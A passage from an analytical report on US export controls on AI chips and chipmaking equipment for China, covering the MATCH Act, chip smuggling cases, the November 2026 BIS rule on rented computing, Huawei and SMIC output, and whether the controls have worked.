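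Šefčovič may be right that few machines have left Europe illegally, but SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei on ASML machines it was allowed to buy. Enforcing the European rules effectively therefore doesn't resolve the complaint that they permit too much.

The second objection is lost sales. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is probably close to its annual sales in China, so it is best read as an upper limit. China provided 19 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of revenue at Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials. These companies spend some of that revenue on the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors.

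China could also retaliate. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their first rules, China announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Carmakers in Europe soon ran short of basic chips.

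The bill's sponsors reply that voluntary alignment has been too slow and that Chinese companies have used the delay to stockpile. They also argue that controls on individual factories are easy to evade. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that they worry a Chinese company can buy equipment for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one. A countrywide ban would remove the need to work out where each machine ends up.

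The sponsors have a strong case on servicing, because the present rules penalise American toolmakers while leaving ASML and Tokyo Electron free to maintain machines in the same factories. The sponsors' case for banning nearly all immersion machines is weaker, because the ban would also affect the production of ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it couldn't expand that production without new machines.

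Critics add that a ban would push China to build its own equipment, which it is already doing. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market grew from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the brokerage Bernstein, even though ASML was selling to China throughout. Chinese companies are furthest behind in lithography, so a ban there would be the hardest for them to get around. A servicing ban also creates a risk that a Chinese lithography company could hire ASML's local engineers and learn from the machines they used to maintain.

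The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Congress may have settled the text by then, in which case Trump could stop the measure only by vetoing the whole defence bill.

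## Smuggling, rented computing and the November 2026 rule

Controls on equipment make it harder for China to produce its own AI chips, but Chinese companies can still buy American ones from smugglers or rent them in data centres outside China. Smuggling was always illegal, but renting looked legal until November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

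### How the chips get out

A smuggler first needs a buyer whom the seller will accept. For example, a company in Malaysia orders servers for a data centre it claims to be building and signs a statement that the servers will stay there. It then resells them to another company, which ships them to China under a false description. Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers, which sell partly through distributors, so Nvidia may never have heard of the company that places the final order.

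Renting computing power requires no false paperwork. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company was to run the servers, which INF Tech would access remotely.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This could reflect chip smuggling or rented computing, and import figures can't distinguish between them. The figures also include chips for American cloud companies with data centres in the region.

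### How many chips smugglers move

The most cited estimate comes from a June 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. With no direct count, they extrapolated from reported deals and other indirect evidence, and made assumptions about how much smuggling went unreported. The range is so wide that the median is little more than an informed guess.

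If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they had as much processing power as about 940,000 H20s, close to the roughly one million H20s that analysts estimate Nvidia sold legally in 2024.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months, mostly on the evidence of sales contracts and people in the trade. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 20,000 chips. American prosecutors have since described some of the networks:

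| Case announced | Goods and route | Value | Status at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | H100s and other chips, through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | Charges against two people |
| November 2025, Florida | 400 A100s through Malaysia, plus failed attempts to send H100s and H200s | $3.9 million in payments from China | Charges against four people |
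| December 2025, Texas | H100s and H200s with the labels of a fake brand | At least $160 million, including failed attempts | Guilty pleas from one man and his company; charges against two others |
| March 2026, New York | Servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion sold to a middleman, of which at least $510 million allegedly went to China within weeks | Charges against three people |

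The New York defendants include a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Prosecutors did not charge the company. They allege that the group set out dummy servers for inspectors to find after the real ones had left for China.

If that is right, the low end of the CNAS range is hard to believe for 2025. At the same $50,000 per chip, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips, and that amount covers only one network over a short period. The cases are much less informative about the high end, because nobody knows what share of the networks investigators have found.

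Policy changes can make enforcement awkward. Prosecutors announced the Texas case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

### Who looks for them

BIS is small for this job. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before but less than the $303 million BIS had requested. Its 500 to 600 staff also handle controls on other items, from machine tools to viruses. About a dozen of them work abroad as export control officers, who carry out the on-site checks. When CNAS published its estimate, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

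An officer who finds the servers in place can confirm only that they were there that day. BIS depends on the local police for anything more forceful than a visit.

Its licensing staff have struggled too. In October 2025 a business lobby complained that "thousands of licenses worth billions of dollars" had piled up at the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports* (2025). Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate, but Reuters had reported near paralysis at the agency that August. More licence requirements will be of limited use if staff can't keep up with the applications.

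### Checks, trackers and rewards

**Customer checks** are the oldest remedy. A seller can ask who owns the buyer, whether the data centre exists and whether it has enough electricity for the order. These checks should expose a shell company with no building. They are less likely to catch a real data-centre operator that resells some of its servers, and they won't stop a fraud in which the seller's own staff take part.

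**Location verification** would let a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken sets a maximum distance:

**Maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km**

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, just across the border from Singapore. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up beyond the physical limit, so faking a nearby location requires extracting the chip's key or cloning the chip. If a smuggler disconnects the chip, officials learn that it is missing but not where it went.

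The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have to report chips found in the wrong place. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) listed chip tracking among the proposals senators were considering.

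Nvidia has built optional software that can check a chip's location, but it opposes making such checks mandatory, arguing that tracking features could become security holes. Chinese regulators have already questioned the company about possible "backdoors" in the H20, so it has a real commercial reason to worry. A location check doesn't require a remote off switch, though critics of the bill sometimes treat the two as the same thing.

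**Whistleblower rewards** would pay people inside the networks to report smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two senators proposed in April 2025, would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. This remedy is the best suited to cases like the alleged Super Micro scheme, because warehouse workers and accountants tend to know when servers are fake. It also requires no change to the chips. But BIS would have more tips to investigate, and informants would receive little if the smuggler is a shell company with no assets in the United States.

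Location verification does not address renting, because a customer can use a chip in Jakarta remotely without moving it. To police renting, officials need to know who is using the chip.

### The data-centre control

BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 puts that job mainly on chip sellers and data-centre operators. Its new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre that the exporter knows will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP scores. For H100s, the threshold works out as follows:

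**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips**

National Law Review does the same calculation for Nvidia's newer chips and gets 334 B200s, or about five racks of 72. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta were B200s, they would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

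The control applies anywhere outside the United States, including allied countries and foreign data centres run by American companies. A Chinese company can still rent the same chips in Texas without triggering the control, because those chips were never exported.

**Linked sites.** Sites that share workloads "as a unified whole" count as one, according to WilmerHale, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings. If a Chinese company uses 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Bangkok as one system, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. If it rents them from unconnected companies and uses them separately, each site seems to stay below the threshold. That would be enough to run a model or do small experiments, but a single large training run would need a link between the sites.

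**Parent companies and other customers.** The control depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese group can't avoid it by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary. It also covers customers from elsewhere that train models for a company from a D:5 country, take part in that training, or provide the company with models, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Read literally, this means a French AI company that rents 1,000 H100s in Paris and supplies its model to a Chinese carmaker could create a licensing problem for the data centre.

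**What sellers must find out.** BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the seller must resolve the doubt, or BIS will presume the seller knew of a prohibited use. This is the most useful part of the control because sellers no longer benefit from not asking. A seller that wants to keep supplying data centres without a licence also has a reason to press them for their customers' names.

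If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips are delivered and crosses the threshold, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. The operator is responsible even if it bought the servers second-hand. Morrison Foerster notes that a company that knows of the prohibited use can't rely on the de minimis rule, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the licence requirement.

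Data centres that were already providing this much computing to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Computing used only for recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products or content, is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This helps online retailers and social media companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. But a system that also generates text, images or video doesn't qualify, so ByteDance couldn't use the exemption for a cluster that recommends videos by day and trains a chatbot at night. Katten warns that the rule appears to contradict itself, because its preamble suggests that operators serving recommender systems may continue for only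 90 days before they too need a licence.

Officials will review applications case by case, and no licence exceptions are available. The policy is milder than the one for selling chips to Chinese companies, which mostly face a presumption of denial. The difference makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a renter but can't recall a chip already in China. But BIS could approve many of the arrangements the rule was written to stop, and outsiders would have little way of knowing.

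### What 760 H100s can train

In training, developers typically get around 40 per cent of an H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second. So 760 H100s do:

**760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 = about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second**

That is about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. The table applies this rate to Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4. For the two Chinese models, it uses DeepSeek's reported chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s.

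| Training job | Computing used | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Turning DeepSeek V3 into the reasoning model R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| DeepSeek V3's final training run (2024) | 2.8 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 2 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 53 years |

A company that stays just below the threshold therefore can't train a leading 2025 model from scratch, let alone a 2026 one. Given enough time, it could reproduce a good 2024 model, though the figures leave out the experiments that come before the final training run. It could also improve a strong model that someone else has released within days, or use the chips to serve customers. The threshold is sensible if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented chips, but it does much less to stop them from adapting and running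 models.

The threshold also measures speed, not total computing. A customer with 800 H100s for a day appears to exceed it, while one with 700 for a year does not, even though the second does more than 300 times as much computing.

### Does BIS have the power?

WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose all of the rule. Congress gave BIS authority over exports, reexports and transfers of items, but someone who rents out computing ships nothing to the customer. For years BIS advised that such rentals were outside the EAR. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over these rentals. The bill has passed the House but has not become law.

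BIS can reply that it is licensing the chips, not the service. It has long restricted goods according to what the recipient will do with them, and requiring a licence for new chips going to a data centre with large Chinese customers seems consistent with that practice. The argument is weaker for a chip that left the United States two years ago, though the EAR's definition of a transfer includes a change of use. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline, because an operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips hasn't exported, moved or changed anything. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

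The headquarters rule of 2023 requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" from a D:5 country or Macau. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now also maintains that this rule always covered data centres where such a company used more than half of the computing, and urges anyone who broke it to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls this claim about past deployments contestable. That seems too mild, given BIS's own earlier advice on cloud computing. An operator that came forward would be confessing to something it had good reason to think was legal.

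Nvidia seems to have adopted the same 50 per cent cutoff. Earlier in November it told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Meeting that condition won't satisfy section 744.24. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a 49 per cent Chinese share is 4,900 chips, more than six times the new threshold.

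A court may not settle any of this soon, because ECRA shields BIS from most ordinary legal challenges. BIS also relied on ECRA to issue the rule without first asking for public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

### Can BIS enforce it?

A data-centre operator knows which customer pays the bill but may not know who owns that customer, and it usually can't see what the customer is training or for whom. A Chinese company could rent computing through a reseller whose ownership records show no link to China, much as smugglers buy chips through one. BIS would then need evidence from inside the reseller, in a country where it may have no officer.

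Large training runs are easier to notice than small rentals because they occupy many chips for months and use a lot of electricity. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could use those figures to spot a site that imported 10,000 chips but draws enough power for only 2,000. They would still need customer records to find out who was using the rest.

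Washington is also putting pressure on foreign governments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. This pressure may achieve more than BIS's inspectors could, because a host government can enter a data centre whenever it likes. But enforcement then depends on how hard the White House is willing to push countries it wants as partners.

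BIS's commitment to the rule is also in doubt, because its announcement attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this distancing unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. That attribution may be incomplete. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who said Commerce was completing the rule itself. Whoever drafted it, BIS's staff will decide which rentals to approve and which operators to investigate, so the agency has ample discretion to apply the rule weakly if it dislikes it.

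## What the chip controls did to China and to US firms

Four years after the first chip rule, the United States has a very large lead over China in AI computing power and a lead of several months in AI models. China makes many more AI chips than it did in 2022, but still too few for its own companies. Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business but has still grown several times larger. People who think the controls worked and people who think they failed can agree on most of this, but they disagree about what would have happened without the controls.

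### Computing power

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. These October 2026 estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI, which derived them from customs records. They count chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, but it counted only supercomputers, so the two sets of figures don't show that China's share has fallen.

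Smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Without them, a 10 per cent share of the world's computing power would be closer to 7 per cent.

Huawei is now China's leading maker of AI chips. Epoch AI compares its output with Nvidia's by converting chips into "H100-equivalents", which express a chip's arithmetic speed on paper as a multiple of the H100's. Its median estimates for 2026 are:

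| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power because the average Nvidia chip is more than six times as fast. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* puts Chinese vendors' share of the world market at about 13 per cent in 2026. That figure includes Huawei's Chinese competitors and seems to be based on the number of chips, without adjusting for speed.

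Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, is better suited to running models than to training them. It does arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100 but reads its memory at least as fast. If it costs around $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it moves about as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. Epoch breaks down the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

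| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer legally buy. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of this memory before the restriction took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling figures are much less certain. Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative.

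Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch calculates the gap by multiplying how much more usable memory Nvidia has by how much more computing power Nvidia pairs with each gigabyte.

**2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200 times Huawei's output**

**2028: 11 × 9 = about 100 times Huawei's output**

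In this projection, Chinese memory makers catch up quickly, but Nvidia's chips pull further ahead of Huawei's. The projected gap between Nvidia and Huawei could be well off, because Nvidia may still change how much memory its 2028 chips have. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei.

### SMIC's factories

SMIC makes the processors for Huawei's AI chips as well as its phones. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a recent Huawei phone processor and measured its circuits under an electron microscope. SMIC's newest process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, which is several generations old. SMIC does this without EUV machines, by printing the finest layers in several passes. Apple's low-power core is 20 per cent faster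 than the Huawei processor's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts.

AI chips are harder for SMIC to make than phone chips because they are larger, and a single defect can ruin a whole die. Epoch illustrates this by assuming that 70 per cent of dies work at 137 square millimetres, the size of an earlier Huawei phone processor. With the same density of defects, the share of larger dies that work is:

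**Yield = 0.7^(die area ÷ 137)**

This gives about 18 per cent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C and 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. That is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, even though each one then does less.

Figures for actual yields are hard to find. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, fail to meet their targets. Morgan Stanley expected a yield of 30 per cent on SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025, but Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took that number from a snippet of the bank's report posted on social media.

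Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that did the teardown, put it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Nikkei's sources, summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), said in February that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 relatively advanced wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. The sources may have used a narrower definition of "advanced", or counted wafers produced instead of capacity. A second company, Hua Hong, has reportedly started 7-nanometre production and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

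### AI models

China is much closer to the United States in models than in computing power. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is a gap of four months since January 2026, but it compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is related to the one between China and the United States, but the newer estimate doesn't show that China has halved its distance. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a performance difference of only 2.7 per cent between the two countries' leading models, though a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

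Even when the gap is measured in months, its size depends on the method. Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 146 in December. The gap is 11 months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and five months if measured from the July model, which it doesn't. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines. In this example, a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of about seven months.

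The United States can have seven times as much computing power and still be only months ahead, because training one model takes a small part of a country's chips. Chinese developers also learn from published American research and can train their models on the outputs of American models. A chip shortage probably does more harm to experiments and to serving customers, which benchmarks don't measure. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though the Chinese companies also charge less and their customers are less used to paying for software.

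### DeepSeek

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 report that the model had less world knowledge than its leading closed rivals because DeepSeek had used less computing to train it. A month later Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research. These statements fit what the companies do, although a developer whose model is behind has a reason to blame its chips.

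DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI. It went back to Nvidia chips. The main problem seems to be that Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI found that this is why Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training.

DeepSeek is now turning to Huawei for chips to run its models. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia and has no current plans to train on them, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited by TechNode (2026). Together, the chips would match about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. They would take up half of Epoch's estimated 2026 production of the 950DT, so DeepSeek may have to wait for them. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports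 that the site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028.

### Chinese substitution

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the October 2022 controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published targets for domestic production in 2015. But it has invested much more since the controls began. The third round of the fund, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined.

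Beijing also tells companies what to buy. In November 2025 Reuters reported that it had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. A month later Reuters reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. The government also wants 70 per cent of silicon wafers to come from domestic sources in 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (Tom's Hardware).

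Chinese buyers are shifting towards Chinese chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. In a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, companies expected to spend 46 per cent of their AI chip budgets on Chinese chips over the following year, up from 30 per cent. Cambricon's revenue doubled in the first half of 2026.

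SMIC used only 68 per cent of its capacity in early 2023 and almost 94 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, when it was also raising prices. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion. SMIC's co-chief executive said in August that most of the surge came from supporting parts, such as power-management chips and components for optical links, so these figures are weaker evidence about AI processors than they look.

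Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing its advanced processes to Hua Hong because the Chinese government told it to. If other factories learn to make these chips, the US blacklisting of SMIC matters less. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its older manufacturing process. China can still buy most of the machines for bonding those layers, but Huawei doesn't expect to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030.

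### Nvidia

Nvidia made $7.1 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2022, the last before the chip controls, according to its accounts. Three years later, that revenue had risen to $17.1 billion, because the company could still sell chips like the H800 and then the H20. But China's share of its total revenue fell from 26 to 13 per cent, because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

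Nvidia's large losses came in April 2025, when BIS required a licence to export the H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and said it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Tom's Hardware has since put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, while Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. Beijing has also contributed to Nvidia's losses by discouraging companies from buying its chips.

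A lost sale to China doesn't always reduce Nvidia's total sales, because Nvidia can sell the chips to American customers if they are waiting for them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that exports to China therefore delay American orders by using up either finished chips or factory capacity. The argument applies well to the H200, which American companies will buy, and to memory and packaging, which are scarce everywhere, but poorly to H20s that Nvidia had already made, because few customers outside China wanted a chip with so little processing power.

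### Other American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put under export controls. It compares the suppliers' share prices around each announcement with the prices that market movements would have predicted, then tracks the suppliers' customers, profits and staff.

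The suppliers lost $130 billion of market value in total. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg puts the average loss at $857 million, which implies about 150 affected companies. They stopped selling to the restricted customers, as BIS intended, but mostly failed to find new ones in the United States or friendly countries. An earlier version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, reports that the suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS hadn't restricted, and that their profits and employment fell.

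The study is good evidence that export controls hurt the companies that have to obey them. But it covers controls on named Chinese companies, many of them outside AI, and can't isolate the effect of the chip rules. The $130 billion is also a fall in what investors thought the suppliers were worth, not money the suppliers had already lost, and investors may have been wrong. AI has since created a great deal of demand for American chips and equipment, which those investors could not have known about. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, which argues that controls cost American companies revenue, relies heavily on the same study, so it adds little independent evidence.

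### Whether the controls worked

Supporters say the controls gave the United States a lead in computing power that will matter more as AI improves. A company needs chips for every copy of a model it runs. If AI systems can do research, a country with seven times its rival's computing power can run roughly seven times as many of them at once, even if the rival's model is nearly as good. The American advantage would then be much larger than a gap of a few months on benchmarks suggests.

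Critics say the controls gave Huawei and SMIC customers they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia and TSMC, and took away revenue that American companies spend on research. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the shift to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, though he also wants to sell chips to China. After Huawei released a phone with an advanced SMIC processor in 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie declared in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (2023) that the controls were failing. In a 2026 teardown, Ahmad came to the milder conclusion that the controls had made advanced chips more expensive for China but hadn't stopped it from making them.

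The chip ban and the restrictions on equipment and memory affect Huawei in opposite ways, though both sides of the debate tend to treat them as one policy. The ban on Nvidia's best chips increases demand for Huawei's, while the other restrictions limit how many Huawei can make. As long as supply limits sales, extra demand mostly raises prices and profits. Those profits help Chinese companies expand later, so the critics' argument gets stronger over time, especially if China can buy the equipment it needs.

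It is hard to say how China would have done without the controls. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, memory and machines before each deadline, which delayed the effects and made imports look healthy. Smugglers supplied perhaps a third of the country's computing power. Enforcement was also uneven. In 2024 Huawei got about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, according to Epoch, and used many of them in the 910C. Supporters can argue that the controls would have worked better with stronger enforcement, while critics can argue that leaks are to be expected.

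The controls also take a long time to affect Chinese models. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it 14 months after BIS announced the rule that banned those chips. The first Chinese models to be fully affected by the memory restrictions may not appear until 2027 or later. It is hard to separate the controls' effects from what would have happened without them, because Beijing was already paying for domestic substitutes and AI would have increased demand for chips anyway.

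Some observations over the next few years would help to tell the two readings apart:

| What to watch | Would favour the supporters | Would favour the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output once the memory stockpile is gone | About 1 million H100-equivalents or fewer in 2028 | Several million, with Chinese memory |
| Training | Leading Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia | One of them trains a leading model entirely on Chinese chips |
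| Gap in models | It grows as American companies train on newer chips | It stays at a few months or shrinks |
| Sales outside China | Huawei has few AI chips to spare | Huawei wins large customers from Nvidia |
| American research spending | It keeps rising | Chip and equipment companies cut it after losing Chinese sales |

So far, supporters of the controls have the stronger argument on computing power. Huawei's output is tiny next to Nvidia's, and DeepSeek's failed training run suggests that Chinese chips can't yet fully replace Nvidia's. Critics are right that China is buying more from its own suppliers, but they haven't shown that the controls cost Nvidia money it needed for research. Their case is stronger when applied to equipment makers, which earn a larger share of their revenue in China.

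The gap between American and Chinese models is the least useful test of the chip controls, though it gets the most attention. Chinese developers could stay a few months behind by copying American methods, regardless of their chip supply. A gap in how many customers they can serve or how many experiments they can run would be a better test, but companies publish much less about either.

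## Trading controls away in negotiations with China

Controls on chips and memory take years to affect what Chinese companies can do, so they work only if the United States keeps them in place. But President Trump has lifted or loosened several controls on China during trade talks. Since 2025 China has also had powerful export controls of its own that it can offer to loosen in exchange.

### Denial and exchange

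A government can restrict an export to keep the item from another country or to get something in return for lifting the restriction, but one control can't serve both purposes well.

Suppose Washington blocks a chip because it would help China's army. If Beijing believes this, it has little reason to offer anything, since no concession would make the chip less useful to the army. If Beijing thinks Washington would trade the restriction away, it may offer a concession, but Washington gets that concession only by letting China have the chip. The economist Thomas Schelling made a related point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), that a threat works only if the other side believes that complying will end it. An official who wants to deny China a chip must instead convince people that the restriction will stay whatever Beijing does.

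Bargaining weakens denial in two other ways. A Chinese company that might lose its American supplier again next year has a reason to look for a Chinese one now, even while it can still buy American. And the Dutch government will be less willing to give up ASML's sales for security if Washington sells exceptions to its own controls.

The best controls for bargaining hurt China quickly and can be lifted without harming US security. Controls on AI chips are a poor choice because China would keep the chips it had already bought if the deal collapsed, while Beijing could immediately stop issuing rare-earth licences.

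### ZTE, 2018

In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to sending American equipment to Iran and agreed to pay as much as $1.19 billion, while BIS suspended a seven-year denial order against the company. BIS activated the order as a punishment on 15 April 2018, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and had paid them bonuses. The order stopped ZTE's main operations.

On 13 May Trump posted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". The next day he connected the case to the trade deal they were negotiating. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS for ten years. BIS lifted the order on 13 July, 89 days after activating it.

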